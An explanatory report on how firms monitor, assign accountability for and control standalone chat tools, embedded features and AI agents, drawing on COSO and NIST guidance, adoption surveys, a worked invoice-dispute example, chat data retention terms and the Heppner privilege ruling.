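# Standalone, embedded and agentic generative AI in firms and how each is overseen

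## What a firm must oversee when it uses generative AI

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces new text, images, computer code or other content on request. Companies use it to draft letters, summarise contracts, answer customers and write programs, and increasingly to carry out office tasks such as matching invoices to orders. Most generative AI that handles text relies on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of writing.

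Firms use generative AI in three main forms. A standalone chat tool, such as ChatGPT, is a general-purpose application that employees open separately and enter material into by hand. An embedded feature is a generative function inside business software, such as a button in an email program that drafts a reply. An agent uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions through other software to reach a goal. For example, it might read a complaint, look up the order and issue a refund.

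The deploying firm is the company that uses a generative AI system in its own work, whoever built it. Its managers need to know what the system does, decide who is accountable for it, and keep the ability to intervene. The difficulty depends on how the technology works and how many companies are between the model and the employee.

### From a prompt to an output

The prompt is the text that goes into a model. An employee may type only one line of it, but the application usually adds standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier part of the conversation and sometimes whole documents. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until it picks a token that marks the end.

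Suppose an employee asks for a payment reminder, and the draft so far ends with "payment is due within". The model might give "30" a probability of 70 percent and "14" a probability of 20 percent. If the software picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, about one letter in five will say 14 days. No step in this process checks the customer's contract, and both versions read equally well, so a reader cannot spot the mistake from the wording.

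Retrieval reduces this problem. Software searches the firm's documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt before the model runs. With the payment clause in the prompt, the model is far more likely to give the correct number of days. But the result now also depends on the search. If the search returns the original contract and misses a later amendment, the letter will be wrong, and the original contract will appear to support it.

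A model by itself only produces text. It affects other systems through tool calls, which are structured requests that name an operation and its values, such as "issue credit note, customer 4417, 250 euros". A separate program receives the request and executes it, ideally after checking that the system has the right to make it. The result goes back into the prompt, and the model produces its next step. Mechanically, an agent is this loop running many times. The moment between request and execution is important to the firm because a check there can still stop the action.

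An audit log is a stored record of who or what did what, when, and with which data. For ordinary software, a user name, a time and the changed field are often enough to reconstruct an event. They are not enough for a generative system, because the same request may produce a different output later. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that, where the impact is significant, firms keep enough information to support an investigation, such as the prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plug-ins. However, a firm can store only the information it receives, and much of this information originates with other companies.

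### Who supplies the system, and what each party sees

A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. A software vendor builds an application around the model and sells it. The deploying firm buys access, connects its data and sets its rules. The employee types the request and uses the answer. The table shows the usual division of roles, though contracts and products vary.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually can change |
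|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data and the model's internals; prompts and outputs that reach its servers, within contractual limits | The model, its safety filters, the timing of updates and retirements |
| Software vendor | The application's standing instructions, its retrieval set-up, usage records | The choice of model, the instructions, which features are on by default |
| Deploying firm | Its own documents and access rights; whatever logs the vendor provides | Who may use the system, which data and tools it reaches, the settings on offer |
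| Employee | The request and the answer on the screen | What goes into the prompt and what happens to the output |

One company may fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by training the models behind ChatGPT and selling the application. A firm that runs a model on its own servers can decide when to change versions, but it still won't know much about the training data. Emett and colleagues point out that a firm has a limited view of training data, model updates and the vendor's own controls whenever it buys a capability from outside, whether the vendor hosts it, embeds it in an application or installs it on the firm's premises.

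The developer knows the model but not what a particular invoice means to the firm. The firm bears the consequences of errors, but may learn of a new model only when the results change. In one of the guidance's illustrative cases, a legal team used a generative tool to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Accuracy fell after a vendor updated the component that turns scanned pages into text. The team caught the decline in its quarterly check and went back to the earlier version within 24 hours. This quick recovery required an earlier version to go back to, and a quarterly check can leave a fault running for up to three months.

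### Monitoring, accountability and control

Monitoring means knowing which AI the firm uses, what data it is used on, and what it produces or does. Accountability means that an identified person or body must explain the result and bear its consequences. Control is the firm's power to prevent, limit, stop or reverse what an AI system does. "A control" is one measure for doing this, such as a spending limit or a required review.

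A firm can have two of monitoring, accountability and control without the third. Suppose a wholesaler uses an embedded feature to draft replies to complaints. It stores every draft, and its head of customer service is accountable for whatever is sent. One night the software vendor switches to a newer model, and the drafts begin to promise refunds that the wholesaler does not give. By noon the firm has noticed the change and knows who must deal with it. But it cannot restore the old model, and the vendor offers no setting that turns the feature off. The wholesaler has monitoring and accountability, but its only control is to ask staff not to use the feature.

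The other gaps are just as possible. A firm that can block any application at its network boundary, and has a director who answers for technology, may still have no idea what employees paste into the applications it allows. And a firm with excellent logs and an off switch may find, after an error, that the department that bought the tool and the department that used it each thought the other was checking. Emett and colleagues try to close this last gap by asking for a named owner for every tool, with both the authority to change it and accountability for its outcomes. Authority is the demanding half of that, because for a bought system part of it sits with the vendor. (What the law adds to a firm's own assignment of responsibility is a separate matter.)

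### Why ordinary software controls fit poorly

Internal control is the set of arrangements that give a company reasonable assurance that its operations work, its reports are reliable and it complies with the law. The best-known framework comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private American body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO commissioned the guidance by Emett and colleagues and published it in February 2026. The guidance applies the five components of COSO's 2013 framework to generative AI.

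The control environment fixes who holds authority and what conduct the firm expects, including a policy on acceptable use of the tools. Risk assessment identifies what could keep the firm from its objectives, and has to run again when a model, a prompt or a data source changes. Control activities are the measures themselves, for example a human review before a payment, or a rule that whoever configures the system may not approve its output. Information and communication means getting reliable records to the people who need them, with the sources and the model version behind an output. Monitoring activities test whether the components are present and still work. (COSO's use of "monitoring" is thus narrower than the one above: it concerns the health of the controls.)

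These controls are not new, but they now apply to a different kind of software. A company traditionally tests software by feeding it known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. It then approves that version and allows no changes without permission. This works if the same input always gives the same output, the firm hears about every change, and software enters the company through the IT department. Emett and colleagues list characteristics of generative AI that undermine each of these conditions.

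Generative AI's outputs are probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so the guidance advises firms to treat them as claims that need validation. A conventional acceptance test can easily miss these errors. Suppose a system misreads 2 percent of invoices, and the errors are independent. A test on 50 invoices then has a 36 percent chance of finding no error (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times). If the firm approves the system and runs 10,000 invoices a month through it, the system will misread about 200 of them. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, describe the same difficulty in safety engineering. Assurance there has traditionally been binary, which does not suit a system whose outputs come from a distribution. Emett and colleagues expect companies to move from a single pass or fail towards ranges of tolerable error on several measures. That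 seems right, but to know the error rate, somebody has to repeatedly work out the correct answers for a sample.

Models, prompts and the documents that retrieval draws on can all change often, so an approval can soon be out of date. Conditions outside the firm change too. In another of the guidance's cases, an accounting team used a generative process to record expenses before invoices arrived, based on past billing patterns. A supplier moved from monthly to quarterly bills, the process failed to pick up the change, and a monthly entry went missing. The team found the omission through a routine comparison of the month's figures with what it had expected. Existing controls can therefore still catch such errors, but the team caught this one late and had to make an adjustment the following month.

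A faulty instruction in a shared AI system affects every file that passes through it, possibly before anyone has read the first one, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a rule gets only one desk's files wrong. Employees can also start using generative AI with just a browser and perhaps a free account. This is how shadow AI begins, meaning AI that employees use for work without the firm's approval or knowledge. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in early 2026, including a manager in a national ministry who reported that 94 percent of its staff used generative AI daily while the policies were still being written. The figure is one manager's account, but it is probably common for staff to start using AI before the policies are finished.

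The fifth, more hopeful item on the list is that generative AI can help govern generative AI, for instance by comparing the outputs of several models to detect inconsistency. How much this helps depends on whether the models are independent, since two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, which the comparison would miss.

None of these traits is unique to generative AI. Online software has long changed overnight, statistical models have always had error rates, and anyone can build a dangerous spreadsheet, which explains why COSO could keep its framework. The difficulty comes from having all of the traits in one product that also writes persuasive prose. The limited evidence behind the guidance is a stronger reason for caution. Its cases name no firms, it includes no measurements of how far its recommended controls reduce errors, and two of its five authors work at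 the accounting firm EY and at Meta, which develops models itself. The guidance is therefore best read as informed professional judgment.

### How many firms use it

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI run from about a quarter to more than two thirds, and much of the spread probably comes from whom researchers ask and how. The US Census Bureau surveys employer businesses every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, and was 25.0 percent in the period that ended on November 1, according to Census figures that the consultancy Kent Applied reproduces in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

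The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its survey question about AI twice, which affects comparisons between years. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, but has asked about any business function since November 2025. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in October 2026, after an executive order. The first two readings under the new name stayed close to the old trend. Under either name, the question covers more than generative AI.

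A count of firms also gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. Willison averaged six successive surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.3 percent of those with one to four. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts use at 18 percent of firms around the turn of the year, but at 32 percent when larger employers count for more. In the same period, employees used AI for work tasks in 23 percent of firms, more than had adopted it in a business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a similar gap between surveys, with use at about 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025 but about 41 percent of individuals using generative AI for work. Executives can report only the use they know about, so a firm with poor monitoring may well understate its adoption.

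Surveys of executives give higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

The most recent large survey on agents comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. No more than 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, while 47 percent were scaling chatbots across the enterprise. The survey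 drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36 percent of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the survey's totals are a poor guide to the typical firm.

Small businesses show the same order. Goldman Sachs surveyed about 2,470 alumni of its training programme for small-business owners in August 2026, and 86 percent used AI. Among those users, 86 percent relied on standalone chatbots, 54 percent used AI features inside existing software and 18 percent used agentic AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 73 percent spend $100 a month or less on it. About 74 percent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy for their employees' use of it, according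 to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

The survey's respondents had taken a business course from a bank, so the shares may be too high for small firms in general. But the three shares add up to well over 100 percent, which means many owners have more than one kind of system to oversee at once. Product names do not always show which kind a system is. The survey listed QuickBooks AI Agents as an example of AI features inside existing software.

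## How standalone, embedded and agentic deployment differ

A firm can classify a system better by asking four questions than by going by its product name: who switched it on, what data it can reach, what it can change without human involvement, and who holds the records. The answers should describe the system as the firm has set it up, because the same product can be harmless with one set of permissions and risky with another. The table gives the typical answers.

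| Question | Standalone chat tool | Embedded feature | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who switched it on? | An employee, with or without the firm's approval | The software vendor, often with a setting for the firm's administrator | A department or administrator who gives it a goal, tools and access |
| What data can it reach? | What the employee types, pastes or uploads | What the application holds and the user may open | Whatever its tools and access rights open, often in several systems |
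| What can it change without a person? | Nothing in the firm's systems | Usually nothing; it offers a draft or a suggestion | Records, messages or payments, within its permissions |
| Who holds the records? | The chat provider, in the employee's or the firm's account | The software vendor, which may pass some logs to the firm | The agent's platform, plus every system in which it acts |

"Standalone" and "embedded" describe where an employee finds the model, while "agentic" describes what the model does. A system can be both embedded and agentic.

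A system is an agent if the model chooses the steps. Some firms put an approval gate before every action an agent takes, so that nothing happens until a person allows it. The system is still an agent, even though it can change nothing by itself. A fixed program that has a model write payment reminders every Friday and then mails them is not an agent, because a programmer chose the steps, but nobody reads the letters before they go out. For oversight, whether a person must approve an action before it takes effect matters more than whether the system is called an agent.

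The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied a narrower test for agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026). According to MeriTalk, the request covered only systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". By that test, a system that searches twenty databases in an order it chooses and then writes a summary is not an agent, although what it reads still needs supervision.

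### One disputed invoice, handled three ways

A supplier bills a wholesaler for 500 cartons at €12.40 each. The purchase order says €11.60, so the invoice is €400 higher than the wholesaler's clerk expected. The supplier is right, because a contract amendment raised the price in March. But the amendment is in the purchasing department's folder, and nobody updated the price in the accounting software.

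With a chat tool, the clerk copies in the invoice and the order and asks for a letter disputing the price. The model has not received the amendment that raised the price, so it drafts a letter disputing a correct charge. The clerk still has to paste the letter into an email, send it, and enter a supplier credit to reduce what the firm owes. At any of these steps, the clerk may remember the price rise or decide to ask purchasing.

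With an assistant inside the accounting software, the clerk no longer has to copy documents into a chat tool. The assistant retrieves the order, the delivery note and earlier invoices from the same supplier, drafts the letter and fills in a credit of €400. The clerk accepts both with two clicks. The assistant has more evidence than the clerk would have pasted into a chat tool, but the clerk has read less of it, and the assistant still cannot access the amendment.

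An agent makes one tool call after another until it has finished. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, builds two safeguards into this loop. Software checks each step the model proposes against the firm's policies and repairs any step that violates them. If the agent reaches its turn limit before finishing, a fallback hands the case to a person.

Suppose the wholesaler gives its agent the goal of settling price differences on incoming invoices and lets it issue credits of up to €500. The agent reads the invoice, the order and the delivery note, then searches the contract folder, where it finds the original contract but misses the amendment. It emails the supplier and issues a €400 credit, which is within its limit. The clerk may first hear of the dispute when the supplier calls. The wholesaler can reverse the credit in its own ledger, but it can't recall the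 email, and if it has already paid the supplier, it has paid €400 too little.

| | Chat tool | Assistant in the accounting software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The invoice and the order, pasted by the clerk | The supplier's records in the accounting software | Accounting records, the contract folder and the mailbox |
| Identity | The clerk's chat account, company or personal; the clerk's own login for the email and the credit | The clerk's login | The agent's own account, or the clerk's |
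| Records | The conversation at the chat provider; the email and the credit in the firm's systems, with no sign that AI was involved | The credit under the clerk's name; the prompt and the draft at the vendor, if it keeps them | The agent's steps on its platform; the email and the credit in two separate logs |
| Human decisions | What to paste, whether to trust the letter, whether to send it, whether to enter the credit | Whether to accept the letter, whether to accept the credit | The goal, the tools and the €500 limit beforehand; exceptions and samples afterwards |

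For each invoice, the clerk makes four decisions with the chat tool, two with the assistant and none with the agent. A firm buys an agent to spare the clerk those decisions, so it has to apply its judgment when it sets limits beforehand and checks the work afterwards. Emett and colleagues describe such a limit for an agent that reconciles accounts. The agent posts an entry only when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. It sends everything else to a person, with enough context to decide. This limit would catch an illegible scan or a missing order number, but probably not the wholesaler's error, because the order and the original contract agree and the agent's input contains no sign that a document is missing.

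The agent's identity affects what the firm can find out later. If the agent runs with inherited permissions, meaning the clerk's own access rights, the accounting log may show that the clerk issued the credit. NIST's design principles of October 2026 instead treat each agent as an accountable identity of its own, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, while the firm holds the audit logs of the systems it acted on, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga. The wholesaler's own logs would then show a credit and an email, but not that the agent had searched for an amendment and missed it.

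### Systems that fit more than one pattern

When an administrator connects a chat tool to the company's files, employees still open it separately, but they no longer choose every document that goes into the prompt, because a search selects some of them. The tool is still delivered as a standalone product, but its access to data is close to that of an embedded feature, so the firm now depends on correct file permissions. NIST's category for generative AI does not distinguish standalone from embedded tools. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) presents the category as covering internal use with retrieval from company data, the web or both, whether the firm or a third party hosts the model.

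An office assistant that can send email may switch between embedded and agentic use within a morning. If it writes a draft and the user sends it, it is an embedded feature. If the user types "tell everyone on the project about the delay", and the assistant finds the addresses, writes the messages and sends them, it is an agent for that task. In a case from Emett and colleagues, a copilot drafted customer emails that occasionally contained internal jargon and unpublished product plans. The firm added filters and required a person to review drafts before they were sent. If the copilot had been able to send emails itself, customers could have read the plans before the firm noticed the problem. NIST's concept paper gives even an enterprise copilot that creates calendar entries as an example of an agent system, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for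 Securing AI Systems*.

A customer-service chatbot looks like a standalone chat tool, but most of the questions have different answers for it. The firm switched it on and supplies its instructions and documents, and its users are customers. *Agent Security RFI*, a paper on the security of agents, describes a pure chatbot as one that returns a response to a message without tools, memory or external interactions, and notes that the line can blur as capabilities are added. A pure chatbot changes none of the firm's records, but no employee reads its answer before the customer does, and a wrong statement about the returns policy is as hard to take back as the agent's email. A firm should therefore count a message to an outsider as a change when it answers the third question. If the chatbot can also look up orders and issue refunds, it is an agent under any of the definitions above.

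Frameworks classify coding assistants differently. Emett and colleagues use a programmer who has a model write code and then reviews it as their example of collaboration between a person and AI. NIST's concept paper lists coding assistants under single-agent systems, according to DHInsights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025). Both classifications can be right, depending on how the assistant is set up. An assistant that completes the line a programmer is typing is an embedded feature, while one that edits files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again is an agent. Programmers have an advantage over the accounts department because version control software stores every change to the code and can restore an earlier version, though it cannot restore a database that the assistant deleted.

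The last case is an agent inside a customer-records system. Alenezi cites Salesforce Agentforce as a product in which the AI component mediates between what people want and what the software executes, rather than playing a subordinate role in the application. His account draws on the vendor's own materials for description, not as evidence of performance. Such an agent combines the difficulties of agentic and embedded deployment, because it can change customer records without a person and the firm depends on the vendor for the model, the updates and part of the record. A firm that treats it as embedded because it came with the software may never set a spending limit, while one that treats it as an agent and looks only at permissions may overlook that the vendor can replace the model.

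In four of these five cases, a connection or permission changes the classification but not the product name. Firms should therefore classify each configuration and answer the four questions again whenever someone adds a data source or tool.

### Rival classifications

Emett and colleagues decline to sort by product name or vendor, which they call "a moving target", because generative AI turns up in so many tools, interfaces and embedded features. They sort by what a system does. Their eight capability types are:

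1. extracting data from documents and other sources
2. cleaning and combining data
3. processing and reconciling transactions
4. coordinating multi-step tasks
5. producing forecasts and draft analyses
6. watching for anomalies
7. retrieving and summarising knowledge
8. assisting a person through a chat interface

Classifying uses by type helps a firm choose controls for each one. For example, it can check extracted fields against the source document and compare forecasts with what later happened. The types are also likely to outlast any product. However, the invoice agent would fall under at least three of them, and Emett and colleagues acknowledge that a single workflow can draw on several. Their scheme also still depends partly on the deployment patterns. They define the coordination of multi-step tasks as work by AI agents, and the last type by its chat-based interface, which they describe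 as often the least formally governed way into generative AI. They also advise firms to record a "deployment model" for each use, but the entry in their example, "private cloud", only identifies where the software runs and doesn't show whether a person sees the output before it takes effect.

NIST sorts AI systems by technology. It is preparing control overlays, which adapt selected security controls from its general catalogue (SP 800-53) to a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* separates generative AI from agents, which make decisions and act with limited human supervision, and treats several agents working together as a further case. Predictive AI and AI developers also have their own use cases.

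NIST has not yet published even a draft of the two overlays most relevant here, one for using generative AI and one for agents. Its January 2026 outline planned drafts of both through 2026 and 2027, with final versions in 2027 if resources allow, but covered only the overlay for predictive AI in any detail (NIST, 2026). *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), the project's page, listed neither draft when it was updated on October 20. The project's new name follows from the executive order that also changed the Census question. NIST says companies will not have to use the overlays. The outline assumes that an organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme with NIST's controls for moderate-impact systems, which many small firms will not have.

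An undated matrix by Bain & Company, a consultancy, uses delivery more directly. One axis runs from individual to enterprise use and the other from ready-made to tailored systems. This gives four types, which are personal productivity AI, amplified intelligence AI (tools that work with confidential data), embedded assistant AI and digital worker AI. Bain stresses acceptable-use rules and training for chat tools, and a risk review before firms buy embedded assistants. For digital workers, it wants traceability and human involvement in critical workflows. The four types are close to the three patterns and add a useful distinction between a plain chat tool and one connected to confidential data. But Bain places copilots with chat tools, in the type it associates with individual productivity, while NIST's concept paper uses an enterprise copilot to illustrate agents. The matrix also gives no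 data to support its categories.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by what they are used for. It prohibits certain practices and attaches its heaviest remaining duties to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Whether a system is standalone, embedded or agentic makes little difference to whether its use is listed. Handling the carton dispute is not a listed use, so all three versions fall outside the high-risk class, including the one in which software issues a credit by itself.

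The security guidance supports treating agents as a separate category more strongly than it supports separating standalone from embedded systems. NIST covers agents in a separate overlay, and it left systems that only retrieve documents or generate text out of its planned project on agent identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* (2026). The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, has separate guides for language models, for agents and for the protocol that connects models to tools, all co-written with two security vendors, according to Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*. However, NIST's draft profile on cybersecurity and AI uses a single term for standalone systems and applications with AI built in, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.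 A single term is reasonable for a security engineer, who faces similar attacks on both, but less helpful to a manager who wants to know which systems are in use. An employee can start using a chat tool without telling anyone, while an embedded feature arrives in software the firm already knows it has.

### Does the pattern determine the oversight burden?

The case for sorting by pattern rests on three premises.

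1. Overseeing an AI system consists of monitoring it, making someone accountable for it and keeping control of it.
2. How difficult this is depends on who switched the system on, what data it reaches, what it changes without a person and who holds the records.
3. The pattern settles the answers to those four questions.

If all three premises are true, a firm can tell from the deployment pattern how demanding its oversight will be. The first premise is close to a definition, and most of the disagreement is about the other two.

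Products that mix patterns challenge the claim that the pattern settles the four answers. One reply is to combine the oversight requirements, so that the agent in the customer-records system is overseen as both an agent and an embedded feature. NIST takes this approach with its overlays, which organisations can combine when they use several types of AI. This works, but the product is then classified by its four answers, and the pattern's name is only shorthand for them.

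Differences in settings are a stronger objection to the third premise. Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 300 disputes a month, and 240 of them involve less than €500. With the limit at €500, staff approve the remaining 60 credits. With the limit at zero, they approve all 300, although the system is an agent in both cases. Oversight of a chat tool varies just as much, since a company account with stored conversations allows checks that a free personal account does not. The third premise is therefore false as stated, but the pattern does determine which settings can help. For example, a spending limit does not affect what a clerk pastes into a chat tool, and an acceptable-use policy will not stop an agent from issuing a credit.

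The objection from use is against the second premise, because none of the four questions covers what is at stake. An agent that books meeting rooms needs little supervision. A manager who pastes 80 job applications into a chat tool and asks for the best ten is using the pattern with the least power to act, but the task can unfairly deny someone a job. Emett and colleagues give an accounting example that compares two uses of the same software, which matches journal entries to supporting documents. If management approves the entries based only on the software's output, the firm needs to document the prompt, configuration and model version, and keep enough evidence to show that the control works. If an employee repeats the matching on all the items or a sample, the expectations for evidence may be lower.

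This objection is right that the pattern does not determine the whole burden, but the pattern still matters. How much error a firm can accept depends on the use, and where it could notice or stop an error depends on the pattern. The manager with the 80 applications needs close supervision because of the use. But if the chat account is a personal one, the firm may have no record of the prompt, the ranking or the 70 people it left out, even if the firm classifies the task as high-risk.

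## Finding out what employees use and share in standalone chat tools

Whether a firm can find out what an employee typed into a chat tool depends first on the type of account. The best-known tools have personal and company versions, and the two versions look much the same on screen. An employee sets up a personal account without the firm's involvement and accepts the developer's consumer terms. A company account belongs to a workspace that the firm pays for, and the workspace's administrators choose the settings.

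### One customer file, two accounts

Suppose a sales clerk at the wholesaler uploads a spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asks which customers to call first. The spreadsheet lists 1,200 customers with their contact details, payment terms and overdue balances. The table shows what happens to the spreadsheet in each account, based on OpenAI's terms for consumer services, its *US privacy policy* (2026), *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and its guide for administrators, *Data governance and compliance* (2025).

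| | Personal account | Company account |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the file? | OpenAI and its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere | OpenAI, under its contract with the firm |
| May it train a model? | Yes, unless the clerk has opted out or uses a temporary chat | No, unless the firm chooses to share data |
| Who else may read it? | Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors, for abuse and security cases, support, legal matters and (without an opt-out) model improvement | The firm's administrators, and OpenAI as far as the contract allows |
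| How long does it stay? | Until the clerk deletes it, then usually up to 30 days | Until someone deletes it or the firm's retention period ends; owners of an Enterprise workspace can set a period of 90 days or more |
| What can the employer see? | Nothing in the chat, though OpenAI may tell the firm that an account uses a work email address | The chats and files, through its administrators |

In the personal account, the clerk makes all the choices about the firm's data. Opting out of training covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), so a clerk who opts out a day after uploading the list may be too late. A temporary chat keeps the list out of training, and OpenAI holds a copy for no more than about a month. But the chat disappears from the clerk's history, so even the clerk cannot later show what was in it.

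Deleting the chat may not delete the spreadsheet. If ChatGPT has saved the uploaded file separately, the clerk also has to remove it from the account's file library. OpenAI can also keep deleted material longer for legal or security reasons. For example, a court ordered it to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted, as OpenAI discusses in its response to the New York Times's data demands.

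The company account gives the firm access but doesn't by itself provide an audit log. By default, chats stay until the employee deletes them, and nobody can restore a deleted chat, so a firm that needs a lasting record has to copy chats elsewhere before they are deleted. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving businesses more control over ChatGPT Enterprise* names Microsoft Purview, Smarsh and six other products that connect to the Enterprise version for tasks such as archiving. Some files in an Enterprise workspace can expire after 48 hours if nobody saves them to the library, so an archive might contain the clerk's question but not the spreadsheet.

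Firms can instead keep too much data. Anthropic's business product also stores data indefinitely unless the firm sets a period, according to the company's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. A firm that never changes the default will build up years of customer data in old chats, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

A clerk who puts a customer list into a personal chat account still has that list after changing jobs. If the clerk used a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace instead, the chats and files remain in the workspace for as long as the firm's retention policy provides, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*.

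### When the records are outside the firm

A developer's terms can also matter in court. In American law, attorney-client privilege lets clients keep confidential conversations with their lawyers from an opponent. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York decided whether this privilege covers conversations with a publicly available chat tool. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, although his lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and he claimed privilege over them.

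In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim that attorney-client privilege protected Heppner's exchanges with Claude. He considered it sufficient that Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Whether Heppner was seeking legal advice was a closer question, but Rakoff decided this against him too, because Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative and Claude disclaims giving such advice. For a similar reason, Rakoff also denied him a related protection for material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation.

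In the footnote most worrying for firms, Rakoff wrote that Heppner would have given up any privilege in what he typed by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. An employee who pastes the company lawyer's advice into a personal account might do the firm the same harm. The ruling does not settle this, because Heppner was defending himself, whereas a company could argue that an ordinary employee has no authority to give up its privilege. As a trial judge's decision, it also does not bind other courts. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision from his district about material prepared without a lawyer's direction, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs his ruling with another, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, that did protect AI-assisted work.

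A company account would address only part of Rakoff's reasoning, because Claude would still not be a lawyer. Terms that exclude training and limit disclosure make it easier to argue that a chat was confidential, and AI Law Wiki suggests that courts may treat enterprise tools differently. Rakoff left more room for cases where a lawyer directs the tool's use, since the tool might then arguably count as the lawyer's agent. A firm would therefore be prudent to let its lawyers decide whether staff may use a chat tool on a legal dispute.

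Few chats involve legal advice, but any chat about the firm's business could become evidence. A firm that expects a lawsuit normally issues a legal hold, an instruction to staff to preserve relevant records. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that a hold cannot cover a system nobody knows about. Suppose a customer accuses the wholesaler of leaking its payment terms. The wholesaler can search its email and company workspace, but it has to ask the clerk to export the history of the personal account. If the clerk has deleted the chat out of embarrassment, the firm may never learn what was in it. The other side might still find a copy on the clerk's own devices, as the FBI did on devices in Heppner's home.

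### How firms discover shadow AI

ComplexDiscovery recommends looking for unapproved tools through network monitoring, browser records, single sign-on logs and expense reports. Each provides different evidence, so a firm that relies on only one will miss some use.

When an employee opens a chat site in the office, the firm's network equipment can log which device connected to which service, when, and how much data it sent. A large upload to an unfamiliar chat site would stand out. The connection is encrypted, so the log does not contain the text unless the firm decrypts the traffic. Personal and company accounts often use the same web address, which makes them hard to tell apart. The log also misses AI features inside approved software and laptops on home networks that don't connect through the firm.

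Single sign-on lets employees open many applications with one company login. Its logs record who signed in to which application, but only for applications the firm has connected to it. They don't show when a clerk signs in to a personal ChatGPT account with a private password.

Browser controls operate closest to the point where employees enter data. An extension on a company laptop can identify which account the employee is using, detect a pasted list of customers and warn the employee or block the paste. It works only in browsers and on devices that the firm manages. It may also record what employees type, so the firm should tell them what it collects and limit who can read it.

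Expense claims show paid subscriptions that nobody approved, and sometimes which employee has become the department's AI expert. They don't show free accounts or subscriptions that employees pay for themselves.

A firm's technical records won't show that a clerk photographed the customer list and uploaded it from a personal phone over the mobile network. A staff survey can reveal this kind of use if employees answer honestly. They are more likely to do so if the survey is anonymous and the firm doesn't punish what it learns. But employees may not remember everything they used or shared, and they may not know whether a tool is approved. Combining a survey with at least one technical record is therefore better than using either alone.

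### What the surveys asked

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) discloses more about its survey questions than most such reports do. Okta sells software for managing logins and AI agents, so it benefits if companies worry about unapproved tools. The research firm Apprize360 conducted the survey online in March 2026, with 492 knowledge workers and 292 executives in seven countries. It asked the workers whether they had ever used an AI tool for work "WITHOUT explicit approval" from their IT or security team. Fifty-two percent said they had, and 24 percent said they did so regularly.

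The wording makes the 52 percent less alarming than it sounds. Because of the word "ever", it includes people who tried a tool once, and because of "explicit approval", it includes workers whose firms have no rule and have never objected. All the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the figure describes AI users, not employees in general.

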